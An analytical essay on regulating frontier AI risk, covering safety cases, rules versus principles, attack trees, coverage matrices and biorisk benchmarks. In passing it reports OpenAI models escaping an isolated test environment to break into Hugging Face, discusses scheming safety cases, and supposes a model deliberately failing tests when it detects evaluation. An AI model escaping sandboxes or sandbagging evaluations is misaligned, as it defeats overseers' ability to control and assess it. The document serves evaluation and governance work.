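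Proxies can also cover too much. Read literally, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break a website's terms of service or to use an employer's computer for private purposes against company policy. Prosecutors brought cases on both grounds before courts narrowed the law.

Winter and Bullock chose examples of failure, so their cases cannot show how often legal proxies fail. They accept that an imperfect proxy is often worth having. A speed limit of 55 is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some people drive safely at 60 and dangerously at 50. They suggest using fewer proxies, reviewing rules often, and stating a rule's purpose in its text so that courts can interpret it accordingly.

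AI law already uses training computation as a proxy. Schuett and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk. They call computation a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. They accept the threshold as a first filter because models above it then get a proper assessment. Models below it may never get one, so lawmakers need to keep checking what smaller models can do.

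### Piper Alpha and the safety case

The best-known move from rules to goals followed the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed the North Sea oil and gas platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The platform's permit system should have prevented this, but workers did not follow it reliably. Government inspectors had visited the month before and had not noticed this weakness.

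Cullen's report, *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* (1990), recommended that offshore regulations mostly set goals and that each operator submit a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator has to identify the major hazards on its installation and show how it controls them, including how it manages maintenance and emergencies. Under 1992 regulations, a British platform could not operate until the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, had accepted its safety case.

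Piper Alpha supports this approach because a list of required equipment would not have covered the fault. The platform had a pump, a valve and a permit system, and the danger came from how people used them together. An operator that has to explain how a maintenance team hands over to the next shift might find the gap, although it could also describe a handover that nobody carries out. No British platform has since had an accident on the same scale. But Cullen's report also changed the regulator and many working practices, so nobody can credit the safety cases alone.

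### When the argument becomes paperwork

A Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the Nimrod fleet's safety case for the Ministry of Defence in the years before the crash. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that leaking fuel had most likely reached a hot pipe. He thought a careful safety case would have identified the danger.

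Instead, the people preparing and checking the safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work as paperwork and left many of the hazards they had listed unresolved. Producing a safety case can become a box-ticking exercise, just as following prescriptive rules can. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping the method but wanted shorter documents, written by people who knew the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to discourage authors from starting with the conclusion that the aircraft was safe.

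New Zealand's leaky buildings suggest that goal-based regulation can fail when the regulator doesn't do its part. The Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed construction requirements with a performance-based code. A wall had to keep moisture out, but the builder could choose how. Builders took up new designs and cladding materials, and over the following decade many houses let in water and began to rot. In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), the political scientist Peter May attributed the failure largely to weak accountability. The state had relaxed its control over how people built without making sure that anyone would be held responsible for the result.

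Rot takes years to appear, and by then the builder has sold the house. This delay makes Kaplow's after-the-fact judgement a weak guide. The code set a sensible goal, and it would probably have worked better if inspectors had been able and willing to reject an untested wall.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to the form of the argument. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. This is known as confirmation bias, and the Nimrod safety case fits her description well. Traditional hazard analysis instead looks for ways the system could cause harm.

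Defenders of safety cases reply that the method can include a search for errors in the argument. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want authors to record "defeaters", reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong, and to answer each one. Reviewers can then see which doubts the authors considered. This answers part of Leveson's objection, but authors who want approval may record only the doubts they can answer. A reviewer who gains nothing from approval is a stronger safeguard. For example, Google DeepMind's authors, as Leveson would predict, had missed some routes to harm in their safety case on scheming (an AI system's covert pursuit of its own aims), but outside reviewers could find them because the argument was written down.

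### What a safety case for an AI model contains

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause the harm, that controls around the model would prevent the harm, that the model would behave well even though it could do harm, or that a more advanced AI adviser whose judgement has proved reliable considers it safe. Arguments from inability depend most directly on threat scenarios.

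Goemans and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*, work out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The top-level claim is that the model lacks the capabilities to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. To support it, the developer presents a set of threat models, derives proxy tasks from them, describes the test conditions, and reports the results.

For the hospital example, the developer would have to defend at least these claims:

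1. The threat models cover the ways in which a criminal group could use the model to get into the hospital's network.
2. A model that could help in any of these ways would succeed at some of the proxy tasks.
3. The evaluators tried hard enough to bring out the model's full ability.
4. The model failed the tasks.

A test result alone contains only the fourth claim. The safety case also includes the first claim explicitly, so a reviewer can reject the case by describing a single plausible substitute route. This is an advantage over a fixed test, which can keep producing the same reassuring score even when everyone knows of another route. Stating the first claim does not make it true, however, and a reviewer who shares the authors' background may overlook the same route they did.

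### Choosing for each requirement separately

Schuett and colleagues place each AI requirement on its own spectrum between principles and rules, rather than making a government choose one approach for all of AI. They begin by asking how specific the requirement should be at most. The answer depends on how well people understand the risk, whether they know what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far companies' interests match the public's. Understanding the risk includes knowing the chain of events that leads to harm, so a vague threat model is a reason against a detailed rule.

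They then ask whether the legislature, a regulator or a body that writes voluntary standards should fill in the detail. That depends on who has the expertise, who can update the requirement quickly, whose interests match its purpose, and who can be overruled. For instance, a legislature that hands the details to a standards body dominated by industry may want the power to take them back.

Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023. They think rules on reporting information about models can already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold it. They place security rules somewhere in the middle, because attacks on AI systems are still poorly understood but national security agencies know a good deal about capable intruders.

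Requirements for model evaluations should stay abstract for now. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues found no established best practices and described evaluation as closer to an art than a science. The best way to draw out a model's full ability can vary between models, so the developer's staff are better placed than a government to choose it. The law could name the kinds of capability to test, require independent involvement and insist that the results affect release decisions, without prescribing the test. Schuett and colleagues extend this advice to voluntary standards.

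Schuett and colleagues attach conditions to their advice to begin with principles. Regulators and independent third parties should watch closely how developers interpret the principles, and governments should urgently build the expertise to do so. Developers might have to submit a safety case before releasing a new model, and some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. As best practices emerge and regulators become more competent, the regime should probably become more rule-based. American nuclear regulation went the other way. They say the NRC began moving from detailed rules towards principles in the 1990s because its rules had not prevented the Three Mile Island accident and were also considered too burdensome. The NRC had started with experts from the military programme that invented the technology, an advantage that no AI regulator has had.

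### Seven assumptions, two years later

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions, A to G, and say that relying more on rules might be better if some of them are wrong. Events since 2024 have made some of these assumptions more plausible and others less so.

(A) *Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and changing quickly.* This still looks sound. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine American and international frameworks up to June 2026, says the existing voluntary frameworks were not designed to anticipate this capability. A few months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability.

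(B) *Many safety practices are still nascent.* This is now only partly true. CSIS finds the same four duties in all nine frameworks: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. Lawmakers therefore agree on an outline, but they have not settled what a good risk assessment contains, and they disagree about whether outsiders must check it.

(C) *Developers are best placed to innovate on safety.* They still have the models, the staff and the computing power. This assumption supports leaving the method open, but it is little help in settling who should decide whether a model has passed, because a company can be the best at inventing tests and still judge its own results poorly.

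(D) *Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.* The evidence for this has grown. *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI campaigns for regulation, and its summary does not look closely enough at the wording of each company's policy. Schuett and colleagues say they do not know whether this assumption favors principles or rules. A company that cannot be trusted to follow a principle may also exploit the letter of a rule, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions.

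(E) *Regulators have little expertise or access to information.* This has become less true in the United States. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. But these agreements are voluntary, as is participation in the federal framework announced in June 2026.

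(F) *Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.* This is plausible, since finding a hole in an argument is easier than writing a complete test. This advantage matters only if a regulator has the duty and the power to judge. Nimrod's official reviewers approved a bad safety case.

(G) *Frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.* This is probably still true of the largest companies, which can survive interventions like the government's in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI describes these actions as a de facto licensing scheme and wants a clearly defined procedure for restricting a model. Whether it is fair to make companies guess the standard behind such actions is a separate question.

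The case for leaving evaluation methods open therefore remains strong, mainly because the risks are changing fast and the tests are immature. It is harder than it was in 2024 to justify leaving the final judgement to developers. Schuett and colleagues never fully argued for that, since their proposal depends on close oversight.

### What European and American law ask for

The European Union comes closest to the approach they recommend. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and to assess and mitigate the risks. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic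 risks their model might create.

The code requires signatories to develop scenarios for each risk they identify and use them to model how the harm could come about. It also requires open-ended testing that probes the limits of the model's capabilities and looks for unplanned emergent properties, so developers must look beyond their own list of routes to harm. The code's instruction to read each commitment in light of its purpose follows Winter and Bullock's advice on proxies, since a signatory cannot easily defend a scenario that meets the code's wording without addressing the risk.

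The weak point is enforcement. A company can describe three narrow scenarios and call them "appropriate", the code's word, and the European regulator then needs the expertise to explain why they are not. New Zealand's building code had a similar problem, with a sound goal but inadequate enforcement.

American states require less. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, which CSIS says share a core requirement that developers write and publish a safety framework. It finds that proposals with heavier duties failed, while those closer to existing industry practice became law. Illinois requires third-party evaluation, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used an outside audit.

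ARI objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This appears to be true of American law, but the European duty to mitigate systemic risk comes closer to such a requirement than ARI's wording suggests. A duty to publish a safety framework is neither prescriptive nor goal-based. A company that publishes a framework covering a narrow set of scenarios and follows it may have met its legal duty, even if an obvious alternative attack route remains open.

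ARI wants a government authority to set binding standards, with penalties for developers that fail to evaluate and address the risks. Models would have to pass a substantive evaluation before release, and independent assessors would check compliance. Until a private market for such assessors exists, the government would check compliance itself. ARI calls this a "rules-based" approach and says principles are necessary but insufficient.

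The disagreement with Schuett and colleagues is narrower than those words suggest. ARI's summary does not prescribe a test protocol but requires "adequate" safeguards against any dangerous capability tests reveal, which is itself a goal. An enforceable law can state a goal, as Britain's offshore regulations do, and a voluntary standard can be extremely detailed. They differ over timing and authority. Schuett and colleagues would let developers choose their practices first and have regulators correct them, while ARI wants the government to set the standard because it does not trust developers to hold to their own.

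The state laws have mostly adopted the discretion of the principles-first approach without the close oversight that was supposed to accompany it. Mandatory audits, as in Illinois, can supply some of that oversight if the auditor may judge whether the developer's scenarios are good enough, as well as whether the developer followed them. To judge the scenarios, the auditor needs an account of the possible attack routes that does not come solely from the developer.

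## Enumerating the routes: attack trees and coverage matrices

An auditor can build such an account by listing the routes to a harm as fully as possible and recording which have been tested. The auditor can then ask the developer why a particular route is untested, and the two no longer have to debate whether three scenarios are an "appropriate" number.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two hacking campaigns that Anthropic uncovered in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations within a month. The agent looked for exposed systems, entered networks, collected passwords, wrote malware, copied data and drafted the ransom notes. In the other, AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. A test of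 whether a model can exploit one class of software flaw would have covered only one stage of either campaign. Yet many of the thresholds the paper examines rest only on benchmarks or on narrow threat scenarios.

A list also stays useful for longer than a test. Other experts can add new routes to it, and an evaluator with little money can use it to decide which tests to pay for.

### Opening a safe

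The usual form for such a list is the attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into alternative and joint steps. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, explained the method to programmers with the example of a thief who wants to open a safe:

- Pick the lock.
- Learn the combination.
  - Find it written down.
  - Get it from the owner, by a bribe, a threat or eavesdropping.
- Cut the safe open.
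- Install the safe badly in the first place, so that it is easy to open later.

Most of these entries are alternatives, which Schneier calls "or" nodes. Eavesdropping is an "and" node, because the thief has to both listen to the owner's conversation and get the owner to say the combination.

The analyst puts a price on the steps at the ends of the branches and works back towards the goal. A thief with a choice takes the cheapest option, so an "or" node costs as much as its cheapest branch. A thief who needs several steps has to pay for all of them, so an "and" node costs their sum:

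cost of an "or" node = min(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ)

cost of an "and" node = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ

For instance, if listening to the owner cost $15,000 and steering the conversation towards the combination cost $50,000, eavesdropping would cost $65,000. (These two prices are invented.)

Schneier works out the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment. At first, this is to bribe the person who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. The defender then pays that person more, which raises the price of a successful bribe to $80,000. However, opening the safe now costs only $60,000, because the thief can switch to the next cheapest attack, which is presumably to hire thugs to threaten the person.

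An evaluator who tested only bribery would conclude that the safe had become four times as expensive to open, when the true increase was threefold. A further pay rise would improve the test result again without raising the thief's cost.

The prices also depend on the thief. Someone who already owns cutting equipment may have a cheaper branch available. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a textbook account of attack trees, bases its prices on an attacker who hires other people for each task. A skilled intruder could do the work alone, and hours might then be a better measure than dollars. The textbook recommends modelling as many types of attacker as seem realistic, since a tree takes little time to draw.

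Schneier also drew an attack tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. Its users worried about whether to choose a 1,024-bit or 2,048-bit key. But the tree includes much easier ways to read a message than breaking the encryption, such as capturing the recipient's screen or passphrase, so a longer key only blocks an attack that a sensible attacker wouldn't try. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it keeps refining one benchmark while leaving easier routes untested.

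### The floor and the ceiling

Evaluators of AI models more often measure how frequently an attempt succeeds than what it costs. An attack tree that uses success rates gives a lower and an upper bound on the attacker's chance of success.

Suppose several routes lead to the same harm and an evaluator tests only route 1. Whenever route 1 would work, at least one route works. Another route may also work when route 1 does not. Therefore

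*P*(at least one route works) ≥ *P*(route 1 works).

The success rate on the tested route is only a lower bound on the chance that some route works, however the routes are related. If attackers with the model's help succeed on the tested route 1% of the time, the chance that some route works is at least 1% and could be as high as 100%. Success on the tested route is therefore cause for concern, but a test of that route alone can't show that the model is safe.

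The floor applies to an attacker who can try every route or knows which is best. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) separately treats an attacker who can attempt only one route. That attacker may choose badly and do worse than they would on the tested route, but it would be unwise to rely on this.

The ceiling comes from a step that lies on every route. An attacker who fails at that step cannot cause the harm, so

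*P*(harm) = *P*(step) × *P*(harm, given the step) ≤ *P*(step),

because the last factor cannot exceed 1. If attackers pass the step 2% of the time, they cause the harm at most 2% of the time, however many routes there are. A test of such a step can reassure, even if nobody has tested anything else.

As an invented example, suppose a criminal group has three ways into a hospital's network. Exploiting a software flaw works 5% of the time, deceiving an employee 40%, and going through a supplier 20%. Once inside, the group has a 10% chance of taking control of the patient records before anyone stops it, whichever way it got in. If the three ways in are independent and the group can try them all, its chance of getting in is 1 − (0.95 × 0.60 × 0.80), or 54.4%, and its overall chance of taking control of the records is about 5.4%.

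| Change to the hospital's defences | Chance of success through the software flaw alone | Chance of success by any way in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| Repair the software flaw | 0% | 5.2% |
| Halve the chance of taking control | 0.25% | 2.7% |

An evaluator who tests only the software flaw would see the danger disappear after the flaw is fixed, although the real risk has hardly changed. Making it harder to take control of the records halves the risk on every route.

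A *cut set* is a set of steps such that every route includes at least one of them. In the hospital example, taking control of the records is a cut set on its own, and the three ways in together form another. (Engineers who study accidents often use the term instead for a combination of failures that is enough to cause the accident.) An attacker must pass at least one step in a cut set to succeed, so the chance of harm is no higher than the sum of the chances of passing each of those steps. For the three ways in, that sum is 65%, which is too high to be reassuring. For taking control of the records, the limit is 10%. Evaluators should therefore look for cut sets with few steps that are all hard to pass.

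The ceiling holds only if the step is unavoidable, which depends on how the scenario defines the harm. A group that wants to steal records from the hospital's own system has to get access to that system, but one that wants to stop the hospital from treating patients may be able to overwhelm its internet connection without entering the network.

There may also be several ways to complete an unavoidable step. A thief at the front door can pick the lock or use the spare key, so a test of lock-picking gives only a lower bound on the chance of getting past the lock. To estimate the upper bound, the evaluator has to allow any method and grade by the outcome.

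The chance in question is the attacker's chance of success with all available help, not the model's alone. If a model cannot write a convincing message to a hospital employee but the criminals can hire someone who can, the model's failure does not limit their chance of success. It shows only that this model is unlikely to help them with that step.

Finally, the ceiling applies to one attempt. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A model that makes attacks easier to repeat can therefore be dangerous even if it doesn't make any single attack more likely to work.

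### Coverage matrices

A coverage matrix starts from a catalogue of what attackers have done before, rather than from one goal as an attack tree does. The best-known catalogue is ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It groups attackers' behaviour into tactics, such as gaining access or moving between machines, and lists the techniques that serve each tactic. It also lists procedures, the particular ways attackers have carried out a technique. Version 11 had 14 tactics and 191 techniques. A company can mark every technique its security software detects, and an AI evaluator can mark every one a test has covered.

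MITRE's ATLAS has a similar layout but catalogues attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model's training data. An evaluator would start from ATT&CK to find out whether criminals could use a model to break into a hospital, and would use ATLAS to find out whether they could turn the hospital's own AI assistant against it.

A matrix makes omissions easy to see, but a filled cell is weak evidence of safety. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) examined whether coverage is a sound measure of security, using the October 2022 detection rules of three commercial security products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. They found that products covering the same technique do not consistently cover the same real-world threats.

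Each product had at least one rule for 48 to 55% of the techniques. Many of those rules flag behaviour that is usually harmless, and analysts tend to give such alerts low priority. When Virkud and colleagues counted only the rules that the vendor had rated as high-risk, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. Carbon Black did not supply comparable risk scores. A matrix that records only whether a rule exists also doesn't show how many rules cover each technique. In each product, 10 to 13% of the techniques had just one rule, while Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique.

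The products also labelled the same behaviour differently. The researchers found 191 named threats in the rules, including malicious programs, criminal groups and software flaws. Only 37 appeared in the rules of at least two products, and nine in all three. The vendors generally disagreed about which techniques those nine involved. Virkud and colleagues regard the conflicting labels as equally valid, since one action can serve several purposes during an attack. Companies that defend against the same threat can therefore fill in different cells, and a cell that two companies both fill in may represent defences against different threats.

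Empty cells also need careful interpretation. None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques. For 21 of these, the researchers judged the available detection methods ineffective, often because they would produce too many false alarms. Others happen beyond the reach of the company's software, as when an attacker reads what a target's staff have posted on social media. A vendor trying to fill every cell might have to add rules that make its product worse. In their conference slides, the researchers warn against reading 99% coverage as 99% security.

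They studied products that detect attacks, but the main weakness also applies to tests of AI models. Suppose an evaluator fills the cell for deceptive messages by asking a model to write one email in English. The model might fail at that but succeed with a phone script or an email in Portuguese. Testing several variants of each technique can reduce this problem. Empty cells may also mean something different for AI, because an evaluator can easily test some techniques that a security product can't detect, such as collecting information from social media.

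A matrix also leaves out the "and" and "or" relations that make an attack tree informative. A hospital that can block nine of ten ways into its network has 90% coverage, but an attacker who knows the tenth can still get in.

### Choosing the stages to test

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses both kinds of list to decide what to test. It analyses more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, by attackers from over 20 countries, along with Google's other records of cyber incidents. From these it selects seven representative types of attack: phishing, malicious software, denial of service, interception of communications, two kinds of attack on websites, and attacks through flaws unknown to the software's maker. It then divides attacks into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the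 attacker's final objective.

To find the hardest stages, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to study 13 major attacks since 2010. The experts estimated how many days a typical Google specialist would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars, added other expenses, and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources. Preparing the tools for the attack was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and averaged 19%. Installing the attacker's software on the target was a bottleneck in only two.

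The team then chose 50 practice challenges from a private collection, so that the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental model, solved 11 of them: both of the simplest challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. This judgement covered one model in early 2025, and far more capable models have appeared since.

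The results by type of skill will probably stay useful for longer. The model succeeded on 40% of the challenges that involved avoiding detection and concealing the attacker's identity, but on only 6% of those that involved exploiting software flaws. Existing evaluations had concentrated on exploiting flaws. Without the list of stages, the team might have done the same and missed the skill at which the model did best. The 40% comes from part of a set of 50 challenges, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

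Attackers may be able to avoid a stage even if it usually takes a lot of effort. Preparing the tools for an attack may have taken a third of the effort in past cases, but an attacker who buys ready-made tools can skip most of that work. The experts' estimates show where AI could save attackers the most effort. To set an upper limit on attackers' success, an evaluator would also have to show that attackers cannot avoid the stage.

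The seven types of attack also differ in how much of a route they cover. Murray and colleagues started their own list from the same categories but found that some did not describe a full sequence of events. Phishing, for example, gets an attacker past one obstacle but has to lead to something else before it causes serious harm. They consulted security experts and added complete types of attack, including ransomware, data theft, and sabotage of industrial equipment.

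### Putting numbers on the routes

Murray and colleagues, mostly at the research group SaferAI, had already described how to combine actors, targets and types of attack into hundreds of scenarios. In December 2025 they published detailed models of nine scenarios. As before, they favoured realistic and common attacks, but they also kept only those that AI was likely to make more harmful. The nine range from an amateur who diverts a company's payments to a state that spies on government and defence organisations.

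Each model estimates the expected damage in a year as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each necessary ATT&CK tactic, each conditional on success at the earlier tactics.

The group decided against full attack trees. A tree detailed enough to calculate with would have to describe a particular computer network, and no single network is typical of all hospitals or all banks. There is little data about attacks on any one kind of network, and experts might have to supply an unmanageable number of estimates. Even the simpler method required each expert to make 50 estimates for the model of ransomware attacks on small companies, give a range and reasons for each, and revise them after a discussion. Nine of the 43 experts the group approached agreed to take part.

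For the other eight scenarios, the group replaced the human experts with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made estimates in the roles of five imaginary specialists. On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, its probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average. But its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the human experts expected a much larger rise in total risk than Claude did.

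Expected damage rose in seven of the nine modelled scenarios when attackers were assumed to have unrestricted access to the best AI systems of late 2025. It fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts, whose responses suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers and whose ranges were narrower than those in the original estimates. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

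They make a better case for the structure of the models. AI increased both the number of attacks and their chance of success, so a test that measures only success would miss part of the danger. Someone who thinks the result is too high can also find the estimate they disagree with. Jackson and colleagues favour a similar approach for setting thresholds. Both groups use Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities in which new evidence about one quantity changes the estimates of others.

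Within a scenario, every tactic the group included is necessary, so the chance of success at any one of them is an upper bound on the chance that the whole attack succeeds. But each model follows only one path, and attackers could cause the same harm in other ways, so the model's estimate is a lower bound on the risk of that harm. A reader who takes the nine results as an estimate of all cyber risk from AI will therefore tend to underestimate it, even if every number is correct.

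The largest increase was for the amateur who diverts payments, an attack that depends on deceiving people. The group had no suitable benchmark for that skill. It based the estimates on two sets of technical hacking tasks and assumed that performance on them gives some indication of a model's other abilities.

### Routes that nobody has listed

One objection to enumerating attack routes is that no list is complete. The National Academies committee reached a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons sites, and Schneier concedes the point for computer systems. He recommends giving the attack tree to someone else to add to, then repeating the process, possibly for months. He expects analysts to forget fewer attacks as they gain experience.

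People who favour enumeration reply that every other method has the same gap. A developer that tests a single scenario also relies on a list, with only one entry. A written tree at least lets an outsider add a missing branch and recalculate the result.

They can also keep their categories broad, as Murray and colleagues do when they leave a step undivided because its methods are too uncertain. The expert then has to weigh many possibilities at once, which the group acknowledges may make the estimates worse.

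The most convincing reply relies on the ceiling. A guarded room around the safe limits every branch on Schneier's tree and any he left out, just as guards near a nuclear plant's vital equipment protect against unlisted ways in. If the nature of the harm makes one step unavoidable, the analyst has to be right about only that step.

The objection still has some force where nobody can identify such a step. Asking more people may not help much, because they tend to leave out the same things. Virkud and colleagues studied three security products from different companies and found similar priorities in which techniques they covered. Experiments also suggest that people looking at an incomplete tree underestimate how much is missing. Murray and colleagues say that their method cannot deal with entirely new kinds of attack that AI makes possible.

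Enumeration is therefore most reliable for crimes with a long record, such as ransomware, and least reliable for AI systems that act on their own. But even for these systems, evaluators don't always have to foresee the whole route. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, they first had to leave OpenAI's isolated environment. Every route to an outside system crossed that environment's boundary, so OpenAI could have tested the boundary without guessing why a model would cross it, as long as the testers tried many ways of getting through.

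## Testing the stages that are easy to measure

A team can test whether a model can get out of an isolated computer environment by building one and letting the model try, but nobody can test a biological attack this way. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes such an attack as a series of stages. Someone forms a harmful intention and settles on an idea, turns the idea into biological data such as a genome, makes a living organism from the data, grows and tests it, and releases it. A model can answer hundreds of questions about the early stages overnight, but testing whether it would help a novice with the laboratory stages takes a laboratory, volunteers and several months.

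Evaluators therefore test the early stages far more often. This is streetlight bias, the habit of testing the stages that are easy to measure instead of those that matter most. The name comes from a joke about a man who drops his keys in a dark street but looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there. Evaluators have more reason to do this than he does, because an easy test of one stage can be informative about the others.

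### What a cheap test can do

A fixed set of questions is cheap enough for developers to run on every new model, and the scores show how fast the models are changing. Righetti's *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) cites a British government test of 101 microbiology questions, on which language models' accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that, within a year, the company's Claude models went from below specialist level to comfortably above it on a virology test.

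Slower studies can't keep up with changes like these. A laboratory trial that started in June 2025 reported its results in February 2026, and by then all three developers whose models it used had released newer ones.

A test that is easy to run can also give a warning before anyone has proved that a danger exists. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not shown that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. But the model's scores had risen so far that the company could no longer confidently rule this out, so it added safeguards that block a narrow class of harmful information. If Anthropic had waited for laboratory proof, it would have had to delay the model for months or release it without the safeguards.

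A low score may rule out a danger if every route to the harm requires the tested skill and attackers can't get that skill elsewhere. The evaluator then has to show that the skill is indispensable, but doesn't have to reproduce the attack.

### When a low score doesn't reassure

Barnett and Thiergart object that evaluators can rarely show this, since a single unanticipated route breaks the inference.

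A calculation with invented numbers shows how much one overlooked route can matter. Suppose that before any test, evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. The danger requires the tested skill, so 95% of dangerous models would pass the test, and 60% of harmless models would pass it too. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.40) ≈ 1.4%.

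If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous rises only to 15%. Suppose, though, that the evaluators have overlooked a route that doesn't require the tested skill, and that only 60% of dangerous models would pass. After a failed test, the chance of danger is then still 10%, the same as before the test. The evaluators would report 1.4%, because they don't know about the other route.

To help evaluators find the routes that human attackers would find, Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or the means to train it further for a dangerous task. These advantages disappear if someone steals the model's weights, and they are unlikely to be enough against a state attacker.

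The objection is much stronger when the AI system acts on its own, since it may not need the skills that a person would. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genomic data that identifies biological threats people miss. Such a system might also fail a test on purpose because it detects that it is being tested. Developers can try to train this behaviour away, but only for tasks where people already have examples of the right answer.

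Barnett and Thiergart also doubt the early warnings. A developer that relies on them assumes that models acquire a milder ability, called a precursor, well before the dangerous one. If the gap is short, a model may acquire both between two rounds of testing. The same improvement in training might also produce both at once, without any warning. Nobody can reliably predict the size of the gap.

These are good reasons not to treat a low score as proof of safety. They matter less when the tests are used to warn of danger, since a test that sometimes misses a danger is still useful if people know it can. Barnett and Thiergart accept this, and want developers to keep running evaluations even when they can't justify the assumptions. In biology, what a low score proves also matters less now, because the leading models no longer score low.

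### What eight developers measured in 2025

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, examined what eight AI developers had published about their tests for biological risk. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information about whether they had tested for it. Meta reported testing for it but gave hardly any details.

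For the other three, Ho and Berg counted how many of the tests were benchmarks, which they define as sets of closed questions that a computer can grade. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests (four of ten), 50% of OpenAI's (two of four) and 80% of Google DeepMind's (four of five). These percentages are based on very few tests. Anthropic and Google DeepMind ran the same number of benchmarks, but Anthropic also ran six other tests, compared with Google DeepMind's one.

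The benchmarks varied in how closely they resembled real work. One common set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, contains mostly what Ho and Berg describe as science quiz questions. In part of another, LAB-Bench, a model must find errors that the designers inserted into published laboratory protocols, but someone who wanted to follow such a protocol could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg thought more highly of the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about fixing failed experiments and often depend on unwritten knowledge.

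Models had matched or outperformed human experts on most of the public benchmarks, though they had mostly scored below them in early 2023. Scores on the virology test could still rise, as the best was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

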